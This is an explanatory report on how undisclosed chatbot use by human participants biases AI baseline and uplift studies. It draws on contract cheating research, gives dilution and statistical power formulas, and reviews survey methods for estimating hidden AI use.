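# Detecting undisclosed AI use in human baseline and uplift studies: lessons from contract cheating research

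## What human capability studies and contract cheating have in common

Human capability studies measure how well people can do a task, on their own or with the help of an AI system. AI developers, regulators and academic researchers use them to compare a model's test results with human performance. The measurements become inaccurate if participants who should work unaided secretly use a chatbot. For two decades, universities have dealt with a similar problem called contract cheating, in which students hand in work that somebody else produced. Education researchers have measured how well various methods of detecting it work. Much of what they found also applies to studies with paid participants, but some of it does not, mainly because a researcher controls more than a university does and needs to prove less.

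### Human baselines and uplift studies

A human baseline measures how well or how fast people do a task, so that researchers can compare an AI system with them. A well-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers timed skilled professionals as they attempted tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, was about 110 minutes. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

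Errors in the human times carry over into every time horizon. If some of the professionals had secretly let an AI system do part of the work, they would have finished sooner, the tasks would have counted as shorter than they really are, and the models would have been assigned shorter horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changes the estimated pace of growth by less than 10%. Replacing doubtful attempts is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

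Readers of a published baseline often cannot tell what conditions the participants worked under. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should at least describe which resources participants could use.

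An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares people who have access to an AI system (the treatment arm) with people who must work without it (the control arm). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two arms. Both arms worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The control arm could use the ordinary internet, and the treatment arm could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of 77 people in the treatment arm completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 in the control arm. The treatment arm had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all the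 people assigned.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which researchers randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models, for the same programming task. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. Both groups use AI in this design, but a participant in the Opus group who used a stronger model on a private account would still spoil the comparison.

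Undisclosed AI use means that a participant uses an AI system the study forbids and does not report doing so. Contamination is undisclosed AI use in a control arm or a human baseline, where it changes the measured result.

Companies and legislators rely on this kind of evidence. Several AI developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that uplift trials inside Anthropic contributed to the company's decision to place its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, stays below the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues,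 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners of uplift studies, cites the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

Claims that AI exceeds experts also rest on baselines. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Those experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If some of them had used a chatbot anyway, the study would partly have compared AI-assisted novices with AI-assisted experts.

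Undisclosed AI use usually makes the results of both uplift and baseline studies look more reassuring than they should. In an uplift study, it improves the control arm's performance, so the uplift looks smaller. In a baseline study, it raises the human scores, so the AI system looks weaker by comparison. These effects occur only to the extent that AI helps with the task. In the laboratory trial, open access to AI made little difference to the main outcome, so secret access is unlikely to have made much difference either.

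### From essay mills to chatbots

The term "contract cheating" comes from two British computer scientists, Clarke and Lancaster. In *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism* (2006), they described students who submit, for academic credit, work that they have paid contractors to write. They had monitored RentACoder, a website where freelancers bid for programming jobs posted by clients, and identified 12.3% of the requests as contract cheating. Of the 236 people behind these requests, only 8.1% had posted a single request, and over half had asked for between two and seven pieces of work. Some requests seemed to come from agencies that subcontracted student assignments.

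A year later, *The Phenomena of Contract Cheating* (Lancaster and Clarke, 2007) defined the practice more broadly, as students having work completed on their behalf, and sorted the websites into auction sites, discussion forums, essay mills (businesses that write assignments to order) and feed aggregators. The trade was large enough for Clarke and Lancaster (2013) to analyse 14,438 identified attempts to cheat in *Commercial Aspects Of Contract Cheating*. *The prevention of contract cheating in an online environment*, Dawson's guidance for the Australian higher education regulator, adds that the practice can occur with any type of task and needs neither a formal contract nor a payment. Contract cheating in this wider sense means submitting work for assessment that a third party produced, whether paid or not, and so includes an essay written by a brother as a favour.

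Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to get in seconds, free or by subscription, the kind of text that essay mills sold by the page. People disagree on whether a chatbot is a "third party" in the old sense. Examiners face much the same practical difficulty either way, but the earlier detection research dealt with human ghostwriters, so each of its results needs to be checked for whether it depended on the writer being human.

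### Where the comparison holds

Bought work and AI-assisted work can both look legitimate, with an essay that answers the question or a program that passes its tests. Researchers often have even less to go on than markers do, because they may see only a ticked box or a completion time.

Text-matching software such as Turnitin, the standard tool against plagiarism, does not help with either problem. It catches copying by comparing a submission with a store of existing texts and marking the overlaps. Lancaster and Clarke (2007) pointed out in *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* that bought work has no source to find, because the contractor writes it from scratch. The software also fails on language model output, because the model composes a new answer to each request.

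Contract cheating and undisclosed AI use are also both hard to detect because the helper stays out of sight. Dawson notes that online teaching makes contract cheating harder to spot because teachers see less of students at work. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the AI models hosted on their platform, but could not rule out that people in the control condition had used other models elsewhere. Only the participant is sure to know, and they may prefer not to say. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on their study's laptops and network, yet when surveyed at the end, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using such tools occasionally, in at most a quarter of the sessions. This count includes only people who admitted it, so it is better read as a minimum.

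### Indirect evidence and how to score it

Because the finished work reveals so little about how it was produced, universities and researchers turn to other evidence. Proctoring means supervising a person while they work, either in the room or through camera, screen and software. A process record is a log of how the work was produced, such as keystrokes, pastes, drafts or code commits (the saved steps in a program's history). Stylometry measures writing style to judge who wrote a text. An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that a language model generated a text. In a viva, or oral examination, a person explains and defends work they submitted.

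Researchers test how well any of these performs by mixing in planted cases, meaning work they know to be assisted or unassisted. Four quantities describe the outcome.

- Sensitivity is the share of assisted work that the method flags. If it flags eight of ten assisted pieces, its sensitivity is 80%.
- Specificity is the share of unassisted work that the method leaves unflagged. The unassisted pieces that it does flag are false positives.
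- The base rate is the share of participants who in fact used AI.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged participants who in fact used AI.

Researchers can measure the first two with planted cases. A researcher with a list of suspects wants to know the last, the share of them who cheated, which depends heavily on the base rate. Where cheating is rare, honest people vastly outnumber cheaters, so even an accurate method can produce a list of mostly innocent people. The same method could therefore produce a much more reliable list in a study where one participant in five cheats than in one where one in fifty does.

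### Where it breaks

A student who wants a ghostwriter has to find one, usually pay, and wait. That leaves traces, and Clarke and Lancaster could count cheats only because the requests were posted on a public website. AI help is instant and almost free, and it happens in a private window, so researchers have no marketplace to watch. Someone might also do nine tenths of a task honestly and ask a chatbot only about the step where they got stuck, which makes "assisted" a matter of degree. Unlike hiring a ghostwriter, using AI can even be accidental. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab so that the search engine's AI summaries would not appear.

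How tempting it is to use AI depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's tests still found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Programming baselines, including long and costly ones, are therefore among the most exposed to undisclosed AI use.

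Participants seem to have less reason to cheat than students, because they are volunteers paid for their time and have no grade at stake. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the people who did their written tasks had "little to no incentive to cheat" because they were in-person staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for performance. This is a fair point, but it covers only most of one group, and money is not the only motive. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work may use one out of habit, or out of boredom in the tenth hour of a thirteen-hour task. Such habits matter more in small samples. Ten people in that study did many written tasks over two months, alternating between the two conditions, so a single habitual user would have affected a whole series of results.

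Researchers can also choose the room and the device, which a university can rarely do for coursework. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops for use only during study hours and blocked AI models, email and messaging apps. A team that recruits professionals to work from home on their own computers loses most of this control.

Universities have one advantage over researchers, because they hold earlier writing by the same student. Dawson mentions software that prepares reports comparing a student's work with their previous work. Researchers typically meet a participant for the first time on the day of the study, so they have no earlier work to compare unless they collect a supervised sample at the start. Even then, a prose sample helps little if the task is to write code or keep cells alive.

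The largest difference is how much proof each needs. A university accuses a particular person, who may lose a degree. Many institutions decide such cases on the balance of probabilities, as Dawson explains, meaning cheating must be more likely than not. Even with this standard, many staff don't report suspicions because they think a case would be too hard or too slow to prove. Researchers running a study don't have to accuse anyone. They mainly need an unbiased average, so they can act on much weaker evidence, for instance by calculating the result with and without the doubtful participants. Hong and colleagues did this with the four people who admitted AI use, and none of their conclusions changed. Researchers might also correct for an estimated share of hidden users without identifying them.

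Missed AI use can bias a study's average. If AI helps with the task, the missed cases all push the result the same way, and a larger sample doesn't cancel them. A university that misses half its cheats, by contrast, has still dealt properly with the students it caught. Wrongly removing honest participants also biases the average if the method tends to flag the quickest workers or the most fluent writers, because the people who remain are slower or weaker than the group the study set out to measure.

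## Working out how much hidden AI use would distort the result

The size of the bias depends on how many control participants use AI and how much it helps them. Researchers can roughly estimate both before recruiting anyone, then use simple algebra to work out how far the result would move.

### The dilution formula

Suppose people succeed at a task with probability U when they work unaided and with probability A when they have AI. The true uplift is A − U. Now let a share c of the control arm secretly use AI, and assume for the moment that they gain as much from it as the treatment arm does. The control arm is then a mixture of unaided and aided people, and its success rate is

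(1 − c) × U + c × A

Subtracting this from A gives the uplift that the study measures:

(1 − c) × (A − U)

Each percentage point of contamination removes one percent of the true difference. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task unaided and 50% succeed with AI. If 10% of the control arm secretly uses AI, the control arm's success rate rises to 23%. The measured difference falls from 30 points to 27, and the ratio of the two success rates falls from 2.5 to 2.17. If 30% use it, the control arm's success rate rises to 29%, the difference falls to 21 points, and the ratio falls to 1.72.

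Enough contamination can hide a real effect. In a large American trial of prostate cancer screening, researchers randomised more than 76,000 men to usual care or to annual screening, which included a blood test called PSA. The screened men died of prostate cancer at 0.93 times the rate of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. As *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* explains, more than 80% of the control group had the blood test anyway, outside the trial, and later modelling suggested that screening reduces these deaths by 27% to 32%. The dilution formula gives a similar answer. If screening prevents 30% of deaths and 80% of the control group gets it, the control group's death rate drops to 76% of its unscreened level, and the measured ratio is 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.92. The match is partly luck, since one test is not the same as annual screening. According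 to *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer screening?*, it later became clear that up to 90% of the control group had at least one test, and that the control group reported more testing than the group assigned to screening.

### The effect on statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. The sample needed for a given power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the arms. Contamination of c multiplies that difference by (1 − c), so it multiplies the required sample by about 1 / (1 − c)². A study needs 23% more people at 10% contamination and about twice as many at 30%.

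Medical statisticians have long used this rule. Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* gives a version that also accounts for people in the treatment arm who stop using the treatment. In an uplift study, these would be people who have AI and ignore it. This version subtracts their share as well, so a trial that needs 200 people per arm would need 409 if 20% of controls obtained the treatment and 10% of the treatment arm abandoned it. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, calculated that a trial needing 116 participants without contamination would need 144 at 10% contamination and 236 at 30%, close to what the formula gives.

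The rule slightly underestimates the required sample when unaided success is uncommon. In the example above, 30% contamination multiplies the required sample by about 2.3 instead of 2.04, because it also moves the control arm's success rate closer to 50%, where random variation is greatest.

Most uplift studies have little statistical power to spare. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants. With 30% contamination, 110 participants provide about as much information as 54 would without it.

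A larger sample restores power but, as *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out, not accuracy. At 30% contamination, a sample ten times as large would still give an estimate of 21 points, only a more precise one. Torgerson adds that a diluted effect can be statistically significant and still look too small to matter. In a safety evaluation this may be worse than an inconclusive result, because readers are more likely to trust a precise estimate.

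### Why rare successes are most exposed

Contamination distorts ratios most when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. Suppose 1% succeed without AI and 20% with it, so AI makes success 20 times as likely. In a control arm of 100 people, one person should succeed. If five people in that arm secretly use AI, they add about one more success. The control arm's success rate roughly doubles, to 1.95%, and the measured ratio falls from 20 to about 10.

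| Share of control arm using AI | Difference (20% unaided, 50% with AI) | Ratio (20% unaided, 50% with AI) | Ratio (1% unaided, 20% with AI) | Approximate increase in sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 2.50 | 20.0 | none |
| 5% | 28.5 points | 2.33 | 10.3 | 11% |
| 10% | 27 points | 2.17 | 6.9 | 23% |
| 20% | 24 points | 1.92 | 4.2 | 56% |
| 30% | 21 points | 1.72 | 3.0 | 104% |

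Contamination also limits the measured ratio to at most 1/c, however much AI really helps, so with 5% contamination the measured increase can't be more than twentyfold. The absolute difference is much less affected. In the rare-success example, 5% contamination only reduces it from 19 points to about 18. Researchers who expect few unaided successes should therefore report the difference as well as the ratio.

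Misuse studies often fall into this category because they give novices tasks that are meant to be hard. In the laboratory virus trial, for instance, only about one in fifteen people in the control arm completed the core tasks.

### When hidden users gain more or less than the treatment arm

So far the calculations have assumed that hidden users gain exactly as much as the treatment arm. A more general version replaces this with their own average gain, H:

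measured uplift = true uplift − c × H

Hidden users may well gain less than the treatment arm. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single step, or uses it in one session out of four, gets only part of the benefit. If hidden users gain half as much as the treatment arm, 30% contamination distorts the result as much as 15% would at full gain. The gain also depends on skill. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of learning about it.

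However, people who break the rules to use AI probably already know how to use it. They may have years of practice and a subscription to a stronger model than the one the study provides. Meanwhile, the treatment arm may make poor use of the AI it is given. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* had seen treatment groups use AI less than the researchers expected, and only 11% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through.

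The distortion also depends on which participants secretly use AI. In the earlier example, 20% of people succeed unaided and 50% succeed with AI. If AI never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then out of 100 people, 80 would fail unaided, and 30 of those 80 would succeed with AI. If the hidden users are all people who got stuck and would have failed, their average gain is therefore 37.5 percentage points, a quarter more than the treatment arm's 30. If they are all people who would have succeeded anyway, they add nothing to the success rate, though they might finish sooner.

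AI can also make people slower. Paskov and colleagues note that not every uplift study finds an improvement, citing one by Becker and colleagues. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes unaided and 120 minutes with AI. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and slows down just as much, the control average rises to 105 minutes and the measured slowdown shrinks from 20 minutes to 15. But the people who choose to use AI may be the ones it suits. If they finish in 80 minutes, the control average falls to 95 and the measured slowdown grows to 25 minutes, which exaggerates the effect.

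When planning a study, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that hidden users gain as much from AI as the treatment arm does, then to try half and one and a quarter times that gain. Researchers who expect AI to slow some people down should also work out a case in which it helps one of these groups and slows the other.

### Which way the conclusion moves

Understating uplift can reverse a safety decision. A developer might promise stronger safeguards if its model at least doubles novices' success rate. In the example with a true ratio of 2.5, the model should trigger those safeguards, but once about 17% of the control arm secretly uses AI, the expected ratio drops below 2 and the developer could wrongly conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary. The same bias is much less worrying in a productivity study, where it leads a company to understate its product's benefits.

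Control participants can also change their behaviour without using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes "compensatory rivalry", in which people who know they have no AI work harder to keep up, and "resentful demoralization", in which they give up. Demoralisation inflates the measured uplift. Rivalry shrinks it, as contamination does, so a surprisingly strong control arm is not proof of hidden AI use.

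A human baseline has no treatment arm, so hidden AI use directly biases the comparison with the AI system. Suppose experts would score 60% unaided and 85% with AI, and the model under test scores 65%, 5 points above the unaided experts. If 20% of the experts secretly use AI, the expert average rises to 65% and the model's lead disappears. If more of them do, the model appears to be worse than the experts. Some developers may base safety thresholds on expert performance, and an inflated baseline would then raise the score a model must reach before anyone acts. STREAM gives exceeding a human expert baseline as an example of why a particular score might count as evidence of a dangerous capability.

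Hidden AI use affects baselines that measure time similarly, but the error varies more between tasks when each has few attempts. If a task takes ten hours unaided and five with AI, and 20% of a large group secretly use AI, the average falls to nine hours. If only two people attempt the task and one secretly uses AI, the average falls to seven and a half hours, while other tasks may be unaffected.

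Hidden AI use can instead make a baseline too low when participants hand the whole task to a chatbot and submit whatever it produces, because their scores are then close to the chatbot's own. If experts would score 80% and the chatbot scores 60%, a baseline in which a fifth of participants do this comes out at 76% instead of 80%. This seems most likely for tasks where AI is still weaker than the experts and the participants don't much care about the result.

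Poor motivation lowers a human baseline, which makes AI look stronger by comparison. STREAM warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance, and that the people misuse studies try to represent are often highly motivated and persistent. A baseline could therefore be too high because of hidden AI use and too low because of half-hearted work. The two errors might roughly cancel, but researchers can't tell from the average score. Fixing one can also worsen the other, since a bonus for good results encourages effort but also gives people a reason to cheat.

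### Setting a tolerance before the study

Researchers can turn the formula around and calculate how much contamination a study can bear. For an uplift study, they need two numbers: the smallest uplift that would change the decision, and the true uplift that they most need to avoid missing. If hidden users gain as much as the treatment arm, the largest tolerable contamination is

1 − (smallest uplift that changes the decision / true uplift that must not be missed)

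In the safeguards example, with 50% success in the treatment arm, a doubling corresponds to an uplift of 25 points. If the developer must not miss a true uplift of 30 points, the tolerance is 1 − 25/30, or about 17%. If hidden users gain a quarter more than the treatment arm, it drops to about 13%. Both figures are upper limits, because random variation could push the result below the threshold even with less contamination. The tolerance depends mostly on which uplift the developer must not miss, and it is close to zero for a true uplift barely above the threshold.

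The budget sets a second limit. If a team can afford F times the sample that an uncontaminated study would need, it can keep its intended power as long as contamination stays below about 1 − 1/√F. A team with money for 25% more participants can tolerate about 11% contamination. It should use the lower of the two limits, which here is 11%.

For a human baseline, the highest acceptable rate of hidden AI use is the largest acceptable error divided by the expected gain from AI. If experts gain 25 points from AI and the comparison needs to be accurate to within 2 points, up to 8% of the experts could secretly use AI before the error became too large.

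These limits are demanding by the standards of other fields. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in a typical trial of a complex mental health intervention, about one in eight control participants received the active treatment. Torgerson cites a review of cancer trials in which an average of 18% of patients switched treatments. A chatbot is far easier to obtain than either kind of treatment.

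A pilot can show whether a study is likely to stay within its tolerance. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* (Ainsworth, Marshman and colleagues, 2023) describes how a British trial of dental health lessons and text messages did this. The researchers randomised year groups within schools, so control pupils could pick up the advice from schoolmates. They had calculated that this design would need 30 schools if there were no contamination, and that randomising whole schools would need 48. In a ten-school pilot, they estimated that 27% of control pupils might have received some of the intervention. They assumed that these pupils gained half the benefit, which is equivalent to 13.5% of control pupils gaining all of it, and raised the number of schools to 40. As this was still fewer than 48, they kept the design. By the same arithmetic, randomising whole schools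 would have needed fewer schools only if more than about 42% of control pupils had received some of the intervention.

The decision depended heavily on how the researchers interpreted their survey. At first, 64% of control pupils reported helpful dental advice from a lesson, a text message or friends in another year. But the question set no time limit, so pupils may have been remembering lessons from years before. If the researchers had taken the answers at face value, they would have concluded that they needed about 65 schools and should switch to the other design. A pilot for an uplift study should ask specifically about AI use on the study's own tasks.

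Randomising whole groups would do little against hidden AI use, because participants can get a chatbot without the treatment arm's help. Closer supervision is more relevant, and the formula gives a rough limit on how much it is worth spending on it. At 20% contamination, an unsupervised study needs 56% more participants than an uncontaminated one. Supervision that eliminated the contamination would therefore save money if it added less than 56% to the cost per participant, even before counting the benefit of an unbiased estimate.

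The study protocol should state the tolerance and what the team will do if the study exceeds it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers track participants' actual exposure to AI during the study and set in advance the levels of exposure at which they will review the data, pause enrolment or stop the study. With a tolerance of 11%, a team might review its access rules when known AI use in the control arm reaches 5%, and pause enrolment well before it reaches 11%, because some use will go undetected.

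## Estimating how many participants will use AI

The dilution formula needs a value for c, the share of the control arm that secretly uses AI, and researchers have to guess it before the study starts. Education researchers have spent decades trying to estimate how many students secretly pay for assignments. Their estimates range from about 0.3% to 15.7%, and much of that variation comes from whom they asked and how they asked the question.

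### What students admit

Between 1978 and 2016, researchers asked 54,514 students in 71 samples whether they had ever paid for an assignment (some of the questions said "purchased or obtained"). Overall, 3.52% said yes, but in the samples from 2014 onwards 15.7% did. Part of the rise may be real, but admissions of other kinds of cheating also rose, and a smaller share of the recent samples came from North America, where paid cheating may always have been less common.

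These figures are probably too low, because students who have bought essays have good reason to ignore the surveys or lie in them, particularly without a promise of anonymity. The median response rate was about 17% in the 39 samples where it could be calculated, and more than half of all the samples came from surveys that did not report promising anonymity.

Estimates of cheating depend as much on the definition used as on respondents' candour. *Contract cheating* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 14,086 students at eight Australian universities, 4.38% of everyone enrolled there. Of these respondents, 5.78% reported at least one of five cheating behaviours, the most common being helping somebody else in an exam. Only 2.2% had obtained an assignment to submit, and about two thirds of those said they submitted it. Students paid in 13% of the cases where they obtained an assignment,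 so roughly 0.3% of all respondents had paid for one. The same survey therefore supports a rate of nearly 6% or well under 1%, depending on what counts as cheating.

In the survey, 2.2% of students reported obtaining an assignment, while 27.2% reported giving one to somebody else. Many of the givers may only have been showing a friend an example, but students probably also find it easier to admit to giving than to taking.

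### Asking without requiring a confession

People hide AI use out of shame as well as fear of punishment. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it, but they estimated that almost 90% of other students did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. As KQED points out, the students could be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The answer about peers is best treated as a rough upper estimate. It would be even rougher in most uplift studies, because participants rarely watch each other work and could only report their beliefs about people in general.

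Survey researchers have developed several ways to protect the person who answers. In one of them, randomised response, chance produces some of the answers. Suppose each of 120 control participants privately rolls a die before answering whether they used AI. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everybody else answers truthfully. If p is the share who used AI, then

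share who say yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × p

If 36 people (30%) say yes, then p is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 20%, or 24 people. About 20 of the 36 yeses would come from those 24 people. The other 16 or so would come from people who said yes only because of their die roll, so a yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 120 participants, the margin of error around the 20% is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about three times as many participants. In a control arm of 55, half the size of the median uplift study, the margin grows to 18 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38%.

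Randomised response also fails when people don't follow the instruction for their roll. Participants who didn't use AI may be unwilling to say yes when they roll a one. If all 16 people in that position said no instead, only 20 of the 120 participants would say yes, and the formula would give an estimate of zero, although 24 people had used AI.

A list experiment estimates how common a behaviour is without asking participants which statements apply to them, only how many. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) describes one conducted with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. A control group saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark in some subject or planning to take summer courses, and reported how many applied. A second group saw the same four plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT. Because the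 researchers assigned students to groups at random, any difference between the average counts should come from the fifth statement. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.0, for example, the estimated rate of cheating would be 20%. A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat in future.

Nguyen and Goto then asked the control group directly whether they had cheated using AI. The list experiment's estimate of the share who had cheated was almost three times the share who admitted it. The universities regularly warned students that AI cheating could lead to expulsion, which may have made them less willing to admit it.

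The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It also doesn't protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that they used AI. For most human capability studies, though, the main obstacle is sample size. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement around the average, estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes around 3,000 people in each group. That isn't feasible in a single uplift study, but a company that recruits from the same large panel for many studies could run a list experiment across the whole panel.

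Researchers can also offer incentives for honest answers. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021) describes a survey of more than 4,000 Australian students by a team led by psychologist Guy Curtis. The researchers gave a dollar to charity for each participant, and told half of the students that truthful answers would lead to larger donations. Those students were almost 2.5 times as likely to admit buying ghostwritten work. The team combined this result with the students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat, and with a multiplier to account for cheats who would never confess. For example, if 4% confess and half of all cheats never would, the implied rate is 8%. The team's actual estimate was also about 8%, compared with about 2% who admit it in ordinary surveys, but part of the increase rests on guesswork.

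The incentive made little difference to how many students admitted passing off other people's work from file-sharing sites. The team estimated that over 11% of students had done this. Curtis suggests that students hide it less because they see it as more acceptable. If he is right, the share of AI users who admit their use will depend on how serious they think the offence is. Participants who think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine may mention using one more readily than those who signed a pledge not to.

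Curtis's team scored honesty with the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn points if their answer turns out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 20% of respondents admit to something and the typical prediction was 10%. Each person who admits it earns the natural logarithm of 20/10, or 0.69 points, and each person who denies it gets the logarithm of 80/90, or −0.12. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The method relies on people overestimating how common their own behaviour is. Those who don't share a behaviour therefore tend to predict too low a figure for it, so an honest answer is more likely to be more common than predicted. Researchers usually tell participants only that an algorithm rewards truthful answers.

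The truth serum may not work. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) tested it on 877 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. People whose bonus depended on the truth serum agreed less with socially undesirable statements than people on ordinary pay, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It was the second registered report (a study whose plan reviewers approve before the data are collected) to challenge the method. The study measured agreement with statements on a scale rather than confessions to a particular act, so it doesn't refute the Australian result. But a team planning an uplift study shouldn't count on a 2.5-fold increase in confessions.

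### Rates among paid research participants

Researchers can also estimate AI use from the work itself. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed from summaries produced by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones. The estimated share of synthetic summaries was 46% when they counted every summary the classifier rated as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 33% when they required a probability of at least 98%. With only 46 summaries, random error alone means the true figure could be between about 20% and 61%. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

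Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger study on Prolific a few weeks later, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They first gave the same task to 168 people without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then divided 720 more people among nine versions of the task. Some versions asked participants, directly or indirectly, not to use AI, and some showed the abstract as an image or blocked copying and pasting. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used AI. The table gives the results for seven of the nine versions.

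| Request | Obstacle | Estimated from the text | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| None | Abstract shown as image | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| None | Copy and paste blocked | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Indirect ("in your own words") | None | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Direct | None | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct | Abstract shown as image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct | Copy and paste blocked | 15.8% | 9.1% |

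The indirect request had no measurable effect. A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the estimated rate by a little under half, to about 16%. That is still above the 11% tolerance in the earlier planning example, so a team with that tolerance could not rely on these two measures alone.

The direct request without an obstacle reduced estimated use only slightly, from 27.6% to 24.0%, but admissions fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The request may have discouraged people from admitting AI use more than from using it. This is weak evidence, because each version had only about 80 participants and the admissions don't follow a consistent pattern across the table. It does suggest that fewer participants will admit AI use in a study with a strict rule, even if the amount of use is the same.

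*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes another Prolific survey, in which the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked roughly 800 participants whether they used AI and promised that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Of these, 34% said they had used AI to help them answer open-ended survey questions. About a quarter of the sample did so sometimes, and fewer than one in ten did so very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also used AI when the instructions were unclear.

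This 34% is the share of people who had ever used AI in a survey, so it isn't directly comparable to the estimate that about a third used it on the summarising task. If most of the 34% use AI only now and then, the rate in any single survey must be much lower.

Researchers who run such studies notice only some of the AI use in them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers they believed AI had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These are shares of researchers, not participants, so they can't be used as values for c. Researchers who have run more studies have also had more chances to notice AI use, and the 56 who hadn't noticed any may have missed it or never looked. Nine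 of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey, which did not forbid it.

### Choosing a rate to plan with

Published rates vary too widely for a team to adopt one unadjusted. The recruitment platform alone can make a large difference. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same privacy survey to people on Prolific, where under 10% used AI, and on Mechanical Turk, where over 80% did. The task matters too. The summarising task on Prolific produced about three times as much AI use as the privacy survey did there, even though it took place two years earlier, when fewer people used chatbots.

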